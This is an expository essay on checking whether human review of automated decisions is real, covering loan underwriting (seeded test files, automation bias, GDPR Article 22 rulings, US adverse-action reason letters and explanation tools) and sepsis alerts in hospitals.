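Suppose a regulator finds that underwriters at each of two banks override 0.6% of the model's recommendations. At Bank A, the model is wrong in 2% of cases and the underwriters catch 30% of the errors. At Bank B, the model is wrong in 0.6% of cases and the underwriters catch all the errors. Assume for now that the underwriters at both banks never override a correct recommendation.

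| Per 10,000 files | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 200 | 60 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Errors that reach applicants | 140 | 0 |

Real reviewers also make mistakes of their own, so the full formula is:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly overrides. A log of overrides gives the bank one number for three unknowns. At a third bank, where the model is also wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer could pick 60 files at random, override them all and reach 0.6% while catching about one error.

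A bank can estimate the missing numbers by seeding the real files with ones whose right answers are known, without telling the reviewer which they are. If each bank seeds 100 files in which the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer at Bank A should catch about 30 and the reviewer at Bank B all 100. Bank A can then estimate its model's error rate by dividing its 0.6% override rate by the 30% catch rate, which gives 2%. The estimate is rough, because a reviewer who catches 30 out of 100 could have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 21% to 40%, which puts the model's error rate between 1.5% and 2.9%. The bank also has to seed files in which the recommendation is right, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

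A test with only ten seeded errors can identify a very poor reviewer, since someone who catches 30% of errors has almost no chance of catching all ten. But someone who catches 90% has a 35% chance of catching them all, so a perfect score on such a small test can't show that a reviewer is excellent.

The seeded errors should be plausible, because every reviewer will catch an obvious one, such as an income of €2 million a month. Reviewers may also pay more attention if errors suddenly become common, so the bank should spread the seeded files over several months. It must keep these files out of its lending statistics and make sure that no invented applicant gets a letter or a loan.

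A blind second review uses real files instead. A second underwriter decides the case without seeing the model's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. Suppose each bank draws 2,000 files at random from those in which the first reviewer agreed with the model. Bank A's sample should contain about 28 missed errors and Bank B's none. If the second underwriter catches 70% of these errors but also wrongly disagrees in 1% of the other files, Bank A will have about 40 disagreements and Bank B about 20. All 20 at Bank B are the second underwriter's mistakes, so a third person must settle the disputed files before anyone draws conclusions about the first reviewer.

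Second reviewers can also miss the same things as the first. The applicant's credit report wrongly included the stranger's card balances, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the report more carefully. A blind reviewer would have upheld the refusal. Reviewers would also have missed the error in a seeded case built from the same kind of file, unless the file contained some clue to the mix-up.

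Time records are the easiest check, though they are better for disproving a review than for proving one. Nobody can read three months of bank statements in four seconds, but an underwriter who keeps a file open for ten minutes may not be reading it. Workload can be as revealing as the time spent on single files. An underwriter who handles 400 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has an average of 67 seconds for each, even without breaks. If the bank's instructions call for checking payslips, statements and the credit report, it can tell from its staffing plan that most of those checks aren't happening.

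A bank that combines these methods can also learn why a reviewer misses errors. If the reviewer at Bank A fails the seeded cases after spending only a few seconds on each, the bank should check the reviewer's workload. If the reviewer spends five minutes on every file and still fails, the problem may be training, a screen that hides the relevant document, or too much trust in the model.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

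Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. In a review of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice, as when an underwriter approves a bad loan because the software recommended it. They also overlook problems that the machine didn't flag, such as a forged payslip.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. An intervention log therefore encourages agreement if an underwriter can agree with one click but has to choose a reason, write a sentence and get a manager's approval to disagree. The bank could ask for a short reason in both cases or, if that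 takes too long, for all disagreements and a random sample of agreements.

It isn't clear how far such experiments apply to professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. Three others also used experts on realistic tasks, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to check the AI's recommendations.

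This is good news for a bank whose underwriters have time and answer for their decisions, but less so if they have 67 seconds per file and a daily target, because their incentives then resemble those of the online workers. Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites Stevenson (2018), which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. So a bank that tests its reviewers in the month a model arrives may get a very different result a year later.

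Explanations don't reliably help people judge AI output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. "High card balances, −30 points" may convince an underwriter without helping them check whether the balances belong to the applicant. A link to the credit report, with the name and address next to the disputed account, would make checking easier. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge the output of an AI that is usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give them meaningful help.

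People rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation, which is why the sample log has a field for the underwriter's own view. Recording that view also lets the bank see when someone changed their mind and in which direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this approach to compare people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw the AI's advice and could switch. They switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% or 9.0% of cases, depending on the sample. The study measured only how often people followed wrong advice, so it can't show how many problems they missed because the AI didn't flag them. For a bank, the main drawback is the cost of having underwriters read the whole file before deciding, which many banks bought the software to avoid.

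Measuring automation bias by agreement alone can be misleading. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures it by how often participants agreed with the AI. If two groups see the same recommendations, a difference in agreement can show that one group defers more. But a bank can't conclude from 99.4% agreement that its underwriters show automation bias, since Bank B's perfect reviewer would have the same rate. It has to measure how often they agree with wrong recommendations, which again requires seeded cases.

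### When the score is the decision

EU law gives a lender a strong reason to care whether its human reviews are real. Article 22 of the GDPR allows decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't apply when underwriters really make the decisions, so a lender may be tempted to avoid it by adding an underwriter who always agrees with the system.

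In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (Case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A German borrower whose loan application had failed had asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it calculated their score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions while it only supplied scores. The court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave borrowers without legal protection, because the agency would deny having made a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

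The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An intervention log can provide this kind of evidence, but a refusal rate can overstate how much a bank relied on the score. Suppose a bank refuses 1,980 of 2,000 applicants with low scores from a credit agency. If underwriters who haven't seen the scores would refuse 1,900 of the same people because of their income and debts, the bank could argue that the score made much less difference than the refusal rate suggests. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a court would still have to weigh the evidence.

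The bank in the running example calculates its own score, so it can't shift responsibility to a separate agency. It automatically refuses an applicant with 590 points, which is clearly a decision without a person. An underwriter nominally reviewed the application with 622 points, but spent four seconds on it and didn't open the payslip. The bank would have to convince a court that this was human judgement, and its own log would be the best evidence against it. This gives banks an incentive to keep vague logs, so a regulator should be suspicious if a bank relies on human review to escape Article 22 but can't say how long the reviews took.

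In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a lender could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have taken the same decision. That would make it easier to automate lending openly and weaken the incentive to employ an underwriter who reviews decisions in name only. Lenders need to check which wording is in force when they make a decision.

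Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For credit scoring, both duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

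These rules mostly cover what a reviewer is able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch and doesn't mention seeded cases, so a provider could supply a well-designed override button that reviewers never use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* comes closer to testing the reviewers themselves. It recommends that they know they may override, train on known system errors, see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for slowing the queue. A bank can check most of this in its records, for instance by comparing the bonuses of underwriters who override often and those who rarely do.

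### Appeals

In an appeal, the bank reviews a decision again at the request of someone who knows the applicant's circumstances better than its staff do. The log should show who handled the appeal, whether they had made the first decision, what new information they received and what they changed. It should also separate reversals based on new facts from reversals based on the same file. When the bureau removed the stranger's account and the bank approved the loan, the original underwriter's judgement wasn't necessarily at fault. If a second underwriter had approved the loan on the original file, the first would have been much more likely to have overlooked something.

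Examiners following the *Fair Lending* handbook identify requests to reconsider score-based refusals and check whether the bank handled them consistently across groups of applicants. The bank needs records of both successful and unsuccessful appeals for this comparison.

Reversal rates are easy to misread because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 applicants, 100 appeal and 40 win. The bank can't infer that 40% of its refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It also can't infer that only 40 were wrong, because some people don't know they can appeal or don't expect it to help. Platforms that use appeals to measure moderation errors have the same problem. The bank could get a better estimate by having the same reviewers check a random 500 of the 3,900 refusals that weren't appealed. If they reversed 3% of those,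 about 117 of the people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

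## Loan declines: turning a score into stated reasons

In the United States, lenders must give applicants the reasons for a refusal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B sets out the details. Under section 1002.9, the adverse action notice, which a lender sends after refusing an application, must state the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed a qualifying score.

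The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explains section 1002.9 in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. Lenders have 30 days to notify the applicant once they have all the information they normally consider. The reasons they give for a decline must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs has to reduce them to about four short phrases.

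### From attributions to a letter

Suppose a US lender's model refuses someone a credit card. The lender calculates how each input affected the score and gets these results:

| Input | Effect on score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Card balances as a share of limits | −18 | Card balances |
| Recent credit enquiries | −16 | Credit enquiries |
| Age of oldest account | −15 | Length of credit history |
| Highest card balance in the past year | −14 | Card balances |
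| Payments 30 days late | −12 | Late payments |
| Payments 60 days late | −11 | Late payments |
| Time in current job | −9 | Employment |
| Income | +6 | Income |

If the lender reports the four largest deductions, two concern card balances and none concerns late payments. If it first adds up the deductions in each group, the applicant loses 32 points for card balances, 23 for late payments, 16 for credit enquiries and 15 for a short credit history. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a report from a US nonprofit research centre, explains that many lenders group inputs to make their letters easier to understand and to protect proprietary information. FinRegLab considers grouping particularly important for machine learning models, because a few individual inputs usually explain less of their output.

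Grouping can also hide a reason. Suppose the lender includes "months since last late payment" in the late-payments group, and this input adds 15 points to the applicant's score. The group's total becomes −8, so late payments drop out of the top four reasons and time in current job takes their place. A lender that can change its groups after seeing the results can keep awkward reasons out of its letters while every number stays correct, so it should lock the groups when it approves the model.

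The lender next matches each group to a reason code, a standard short phrase for one ground of refusal. Regulation B includes sample phrases such as "length of residence" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The income phrase would be wrong for this applicant's high card balances, because the model compares balances with card limits and the applicant's income raised the score. A lender might still use it, since low income and high balances both suggest that the applicant can't afford more debt. The letter would then lead the applicant to look for proof of higher earnings when paying down a card would help more.

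A stated reason can be accurate but omit why the factor mattered. In an example from FinRegLab, a model treats late mortgage payments as much riskier when the borrower owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. Giving the reason as "late mortgage payments" leaves out the balance. But mentioning the balance could lead some people to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

When selecting the principal reasons, the lender should rank only the groups that counted against the applicant. Some software ranks inputs by size and ignores the plus or minus sign. If this applicant's income had added 40 points instead of 6, such software would list income first among the reasons for refusal.

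The lender then checks the wording against the file. A letter that cites late mortgage payments is wrong if the applicant has never had a mortgage. This check can't catch errors in the file itself. In the running example, the credit report showed €9,400 in card balances that belonged to a stranger. The applicant was best placed to notice the error, but only if the letter mentioned card balances.

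Finally, the lender sends the letter and saves a copy in the decision record, along with the grouping rules and the list of phrases in use that day, so that an auditor can trace how the attributions led to the wording.

A lender that uses a credit bureau's score to refuse someone must disclose the score under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, along with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. The CFPB doesn't accept this list as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The factors explain the bureau's score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason.

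### Comparing the applicant with others

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but its commentary describes two acceptable ones. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, using either the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing score or the average for all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either of these is also acceptable.

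The earlier scorecard example compared an applicant who scored 490 with a flawless applicant, who scored 700, and with someone who just passed with 620. The comparison with 620 resembles the CFPB's first method, but that method uses an average of everyone near the cutoff. Neither method uses a flawless applicant as the baseline, so a lender could use one only if the results were much the same.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose two-thirds of the people who barely passed have high card use and a score of 620, while the rest have late payments, a short history and a score of 610. Among all applicants, 60% have neither high card use nor late payments, 20% have only high card use, 10% have only late payments and 10% have both. Half of each group has a short credit history. The Shapley values for the applicant with 490 points are then:

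| Comparison | High card use | Late payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flawless applicant | −100 | −80 | −30 |
| One applicant who just passed with 620 | 0 | −100 | −30 |
| Everyone who barely passed | −40 | −67 | −20 |
| All applicants | −72 | −68 | −15 |

The lender could use either of the last two rows, so it could list either late payments or high card use first. The choice hardly matters with three inputs, because all three fit in the letter, but with several hundred inputs, the comparison group can determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

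High card use would again get a share of zero if everyone near the line had it. Under the commentary, a lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, so the applicant could object to a comparison that hides high card use. But the commentary gives no way to tell whether a factor was "principal" except by comparing people. Its two methods also work best for a scorecard in which each factor has its own points. If two factors share a penalty, as high card use and late payments do here, the lender has to divide it first, and the commentary has no rule for dividing it.

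The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can just write "length of residence" in the letter, even though this leaves the applicant to work out whether they have lived somewhere for too short a time. But the lender has to name the real factor, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if its connection with repaying a loan seems obscure.

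### When an underwriter refuses

The right source for the reasons depends on how the refusal came about:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score | Factors the model scored |
| The applicant passed the score, but an underwriter refused | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
| The score fell in a middle band, and an underwriter refused | Both |
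| An automatic rule led to the refusal, such as a ban on lending after bankruptcy | The specific factor in that rule |

Suppose an applicant's score is high enough for approval, but an underwriter refuses the loan because they can't confirm that the applicant's employer exists. This is a high-side override. An attribution of the score might show a short credit history as the largest deduction, and software that fills in letters automatically would wrongly give that as the reason for the refusal. The lender has to take the reason from the underwriter's entry in the intervention log, even if the model also scored the factor that worried the underwriter.

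If the bank in the running example were American, the applicant with 622 points would be in the middle band. The bank could take the reason "card balances" from the score, but it would struggle to add a reason from an underwriter who had agreed with the score after four seconds. If the letter cited the payslips, the log would show that the underwriter had never opened them.

### Testing the tools on 3,000 refusals

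Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well commercial and free tools identify the factors behind a refusal. The project was a collaboration between FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. The team used US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 credit card applicants with a default risk above 10% according to one of their models. The tools had to identify four factors behind each refusal, for models ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

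Nobody knew the right answers, so the team devised two indirect tests. In one, they looked for the person who most resembled the refused applicant on the four named factors. If the model approved that person, something other than those factors must have mattered. In the other, they changed the four factors, mostly for the better, and checked whether the model would now approve the applicant. The averages for the complex models were:

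| How the tool chose four factors | Most similar person approved | Applicant approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The results depended heavily on how the SHAP tools chose factors. When the tools ranked factors by absolute size, the model approved up to 24% of the most similar people, six times the average for SHAP tools that counted only factors against the applicant. For the logistic regression, the gap between this better kind of SHAP tool and LIME was much smaller, with 9% approved for SHAP and 18% for LIME.

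These results are encouraging for a lender that wants to report why it refused someone, but less so for one that wants to give advice. Even with the best tool, 85% of applicants still failed after the changes. Some had started far from approval, and any four inputs have only a limited effect in a model with hundreds.

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the neural network, the companies' tools suggested an average of 137 changes per person, and the model then approved 27% of the applicants. The most successful tool got 73% approved but suggested an average of 538 changes, too many to list usefully in a letter. Across the models, about a third of applicants received suggestions that had nothing in common with the reasons for their refusal. A lender therefore shouldn't present its reasons as a plan for getting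 approved.

The tools often gave different reasons. For the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 factors out of four. Sorting the inputs into 14 categories, such as loan balances and credit limits, raised this to about 2.3. With categories based only on the type of loan, agreement across all the tools rose from 0.7 to 3.5, but there were just four such categories, so their results could differ little. Lenders that use broad reason codes will send more consistent letters partly because the letters contain less information.

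*Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) is more optimistic about complex models, arguing that SHAP and LIME can make them as explainable as simpler ones. The FinRegLab tests support this for some SHAP tools but not for LIME. The paper also proposes judging models on inherent interpretability, global and local explanations, consistency and complexity.

Neither these five criteria nor the FinRegLab tests cover the wording applicants receive. Blattner's team couldn't test the step from factors to reason codes, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies. A tool could therefore do very well in these tests even if a later system reported "card balances" to the applicant as "insufficient income".

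### The US rules in 2026

In Circular 2022-03, on letters about decisions by complex algorithms, the CFPB reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of their explanation methods, especially those that only approximate the model. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

They were among 67 documents the CFPB withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which supports lawyers who represent consumers. The CFPB said it was cutting back enforcement and would now issue guidance only to reduce the burden on companies. It didn't criticise the reasoning of any particular document. The withdrawal left Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. A lender can now argue that no CFPB document in force specifically requires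 it to test its explanation software, but this argument won't help much if the software produces a false reason.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* summarises a larger change, a rule that the CFPB published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Regulation B still prohibits disparate treatment, such as holding women to a higher standard than men, and neutral criteria that a lender deliberately uses as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race.

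The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA's wording doesn't cover disparate impact. NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Regulation B had recognised the effects test since 1977, and that Congress amended the law several times without restricting the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued to have the rule struck down before it took effect. The rule didn't change the sections on refusal letters and record keeping.

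### Decision records in fair-lending review

Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants for personal loans, and its decision records show that length of residence accounts for much of the gap. Under the effects test, the lender would have had to show that using this input served a legitimate business need. A regulator could then have asked whether another model would meet that need with a smaller gap. The stored inputs made it possible to check this by scoring the same applicants again with a different model.

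Under the new text, the gap alone doesn't violate Regulation B. A regulator has to show that the lender treated people differently because of race or deliberately used length of residence as a stand-in for it. Individual files and the model's history therefore matter more. If two applicants have the same score and nearly identical files, and an underwriter makes an exception only for the white applicant, the records are strong evidence of unequal treatment. The bank's change log might also show who added length of residence to the model, why, and whether they had already seen its effect by race. A log with only version numbers wouldn't help. Totals still help a regulator find suspicious branches, underwriters or rules, but they are now usually not enough to prove a violation.

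Lenders still have reason to compare whole groups. Cooley warns that they may face disparate impact claims under state law and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Searching for an alternative model remains important for these claims. Blattner and colleagues found that dropping the few inputs that contributed most to a disparity barely improved fairness and made predictions significantly worse. Automated searches that considered many inputs together found models with smaller disparities and better trade-offs. A lender that stores only its four stated reasons can't run such a search on past applicants.

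Federal supervision may also become less frequent. Cooley reports that the OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations. The checks on overrides in the OCC's examiner handbook are therefore a weaker safeguard than they appear.

States could fill some of the gap. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. In 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over its use of AI in lending. A nationwide lender therefore can't safely design its records around Regulation B alone.

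### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the EU, a person refused by an automated system can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

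A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK was given for each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check this information.

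The Court of Justice put more weight on whether CK could understand the explanation. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which personal data it used and how. It can't avoid this duty by citing its system's complexity. If the actual result differed from the one it gave CK, it has to explain the difference too.

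The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The scorecard applicant with 490 points could learn that lower card use alone would have got them the loan, but avoiding late payments alone wouldn't have. An American lender could send the same person a letter that lists late payments first and doesn't show how much each reason mattered. A phrase such as "length of residence" would probably not be enough in the EU, at least for a fully automated refusal. Since the SCHUFA judgment, fully automated refusals can include those in which the lender draws strongly on an automated score.

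Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

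This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep the full calculation, even if no applicant ever receives it. An authority with the formula and the stored inputs could check whether the plain-language explanation is true, which CK couldn't do alone. But this remedy is slow. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later. Even then, the national court still had to decide the dispute, according to the press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

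### Can people spot the mistake?

An accurate explanation is of limited use if the applicant can't use it to spot an error in the decision. *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes an online experiment in which the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, compared several kinds of explanation for algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed. Participants had to judge whether there was an error.

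The FCA found that the type of explanation significantly affected how well people spotted or challenged errors in credit decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error. *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from the Australian finance industry association AFIA, reports that a simple list of the data used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but helped them challenge flawed logic.

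The experiment may have left participants little room for improvement. In a preliminary test reported in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), they judged 87.5% of cases correctly, although the FCA expected the main experiment to be more complex. The FCA planned for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was looking for, and tightened the usual 5% significance level to make a chance result less likely across its three main comparisons. People in an online experiment may still behave differently from applicants who know their own finances and badly want the loan.

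The finding about lists is a problem for European lenders, which have to tell people which personal data they used. The applicant in the running example needed to notice one false entry, the €9,400 in card balances, which would be easy to miss in a list of 40 items. The bank could put the few entries that most affected the score at the top of the letter, with their amounts and sources, and attach the full list separately. It could test this layout cheaply by planting a wrong balance in sample letters and counting how many readers find it.

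## Clinical alerts: explaining a warning to the clinician and the regulator

A nurse may have only a few seconds to consider a sepsis alert before another patient needs help, while a refused borrower can reread the letter and reply next week. Waiting can also harm the patient. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. An investigator might examine the same alert a year later, with plenty of time and knowing what happened to the patient.

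### One afternoon on a ward

Suppose a hospital's software scores each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert at 35. As with COMPOSER, the alert appears when a nurse opens the chart, and answering "no infection suspected" silences it for eight hours. The table follows an invented patient recovering from a hip operation.

| Time | What happens | What the nurse sees |
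|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | The score rises to 38 | Nothing yet |
| 12:00 | The nurse opens the chart, knows the patient has just finished physiotherapy and chooses "no infection suspected" | An alert that lists a fast pulse and fast breathing |
| 13:10 | The nurse draws blood | Nothing new |
| 13:55 | The laboratory reports a high lactate, a possible sign of sepsis | The result, if the nurse looks for it |
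| 14:00 | The score rises to 61 | No alert, because the noon answer silenced it until 20:00 |
| 16:20 | A doctor on a ward round suspects sepsis and orders cultures and antibiotics | The new orders |

The intervention log shows only that a nurse dismissed a correct alert four hours before treatment began, but the full audit trail points to a problem with the hospital's silencing rule. At noon the patient had an obvious reason for a fast pulse, and there were no new blood results. By 14:00 the software had much stronger evidence, but the rule kept it off the screen. The hospital could let a new laboratory result or a rise of 15 points end the silence early, though this would also produce more false alarms.

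To find this out, the investigator needs the scores that produced no alert, the silencing rule in force that day and the time each result reached the model. None of this would have helped the nurse at noon, who needed to know what had changed since the last check and what to do next.

### What belongs on the screen

The noon alert could have read: "Pulse 112, up from 84 at 10:00. Breathing rate 24, up from 16. No blood results since yesterday." The last sentence may be the most useful, because the clinician can order new blood tests to settle the question. Input attribution doesn't reliably show that results are missing. If the software substitutes an average for a missing lactate result, the attribution may give lactate a share of zero, and a screen that shows only the largest shares will leave it out.

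Clinicians want some information that isn't in the model. A doctor in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* wanted to know what colleagues were doing, and would probably like the alert to show that someone called the physician at 11:50. The hospital has to get that from its call log or the patient's chart.

A hospital that adds contributing factors to its alerts should test whether they help. Suppose it shows the factors on randomly chosen wards and only the score on the others. Each group has 1,000 patients with alerts, of whom 200 have sepsis.

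| | Score only | Score with contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom nurses refer to a physician | 140 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Patients without sepsis whom nurses refer | 400 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
| Alerts that nurses act on | 54% | 64% |

In the last row of this invented result, nurses became more willing to act on every alert but hardly any better at telling correct alerts from false ones, though a vendor could present this as proof that explanations build trust. The change might still be worth having, since 20 more patients with sepsis saw a physician, but it also led to 80 unnecessary referrals. The hospital might have got the same result by asking nurses to refer more patients, without explaining the alerts.

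Hospitals have a harder time than banks testing whether an explanation keeps staff from being misled by a faulty model. A bank can add invented loan files to an underwriter's queue, but a hospital that put false alerts in real patients' charts would risk unnecessary treatment. It has to use written cases or a simulator, where nurses know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

### Lowering the score without helping the patient

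Clinicians can easily mistake the factors that contribute to an alert's score for causes they should treat. Suppose a patient has an infection, and the alert lists a temperature of 38.9°C as the largest contributor to the score. Paracetamol may lower the temperature, and the score with it, while the infection continues to spread. The attribution correctly described the model, but the fever was a sign of the illness, not its cause.

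Inputs that record staff actions are even more misleading. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as a predictor. If an order for antibiotics raises the score, a nurse who sees "antibiotics" among the reasons learns only that a colleague already suspects an infection. Cancelling the order might lower the score, but it could also leave an infection untreated and kill the patient.

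The second version still uses medications given, procedures and nurses' assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. An alert could list these inputs separately from pulse, temperature and blood results, so that nurses don't mistake their own or their colleagues' suspicion for independent evidence.

### How often the Epic model is right

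How much attention an alert deserves depends partly on how often such alerts are right in that hospital. Epic's sepsis model has the best-documented record. Epic Systems released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Tuttle and colleagues report that outside researchers then tested it and got AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5, slightly better than the worst of these results. Wong and colleagues suggest that, besides the use of antibiotics, the developers' definition of sepsis and poor transfer between hospitals may explain why the first version did badly.

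Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, using scores the software produced during normal care. They ran the first version silently alongside it. The second version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and did better at every site. To compare the sites, the team set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

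| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Patients with sepsis per 1,000 | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 41 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 64 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 35 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 18 | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Atlanta or Cleveland. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common. A nurse can't tell any of this from the score and its contributing factors. Adding a line such as "about 1 in 5 patients with this alert develop sepsis here" would help more than making the score more precise.

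These percentages count each visit once, but nurses can see repeated alerts about the same patient. When the team judged every score separately, only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis. Depending on the site, a clinician would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that did. This is partly because a patient whose score stays high all day produces four high scores an hour, and most of them count as false even if sepsis develops that night. A vendor that quotes the per-patient figure and a nurse who complains about the per-alert figure may therefore both be right. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts, which would bring the two figures closer together but could also hide a patient who gets worse, as on the ward above.

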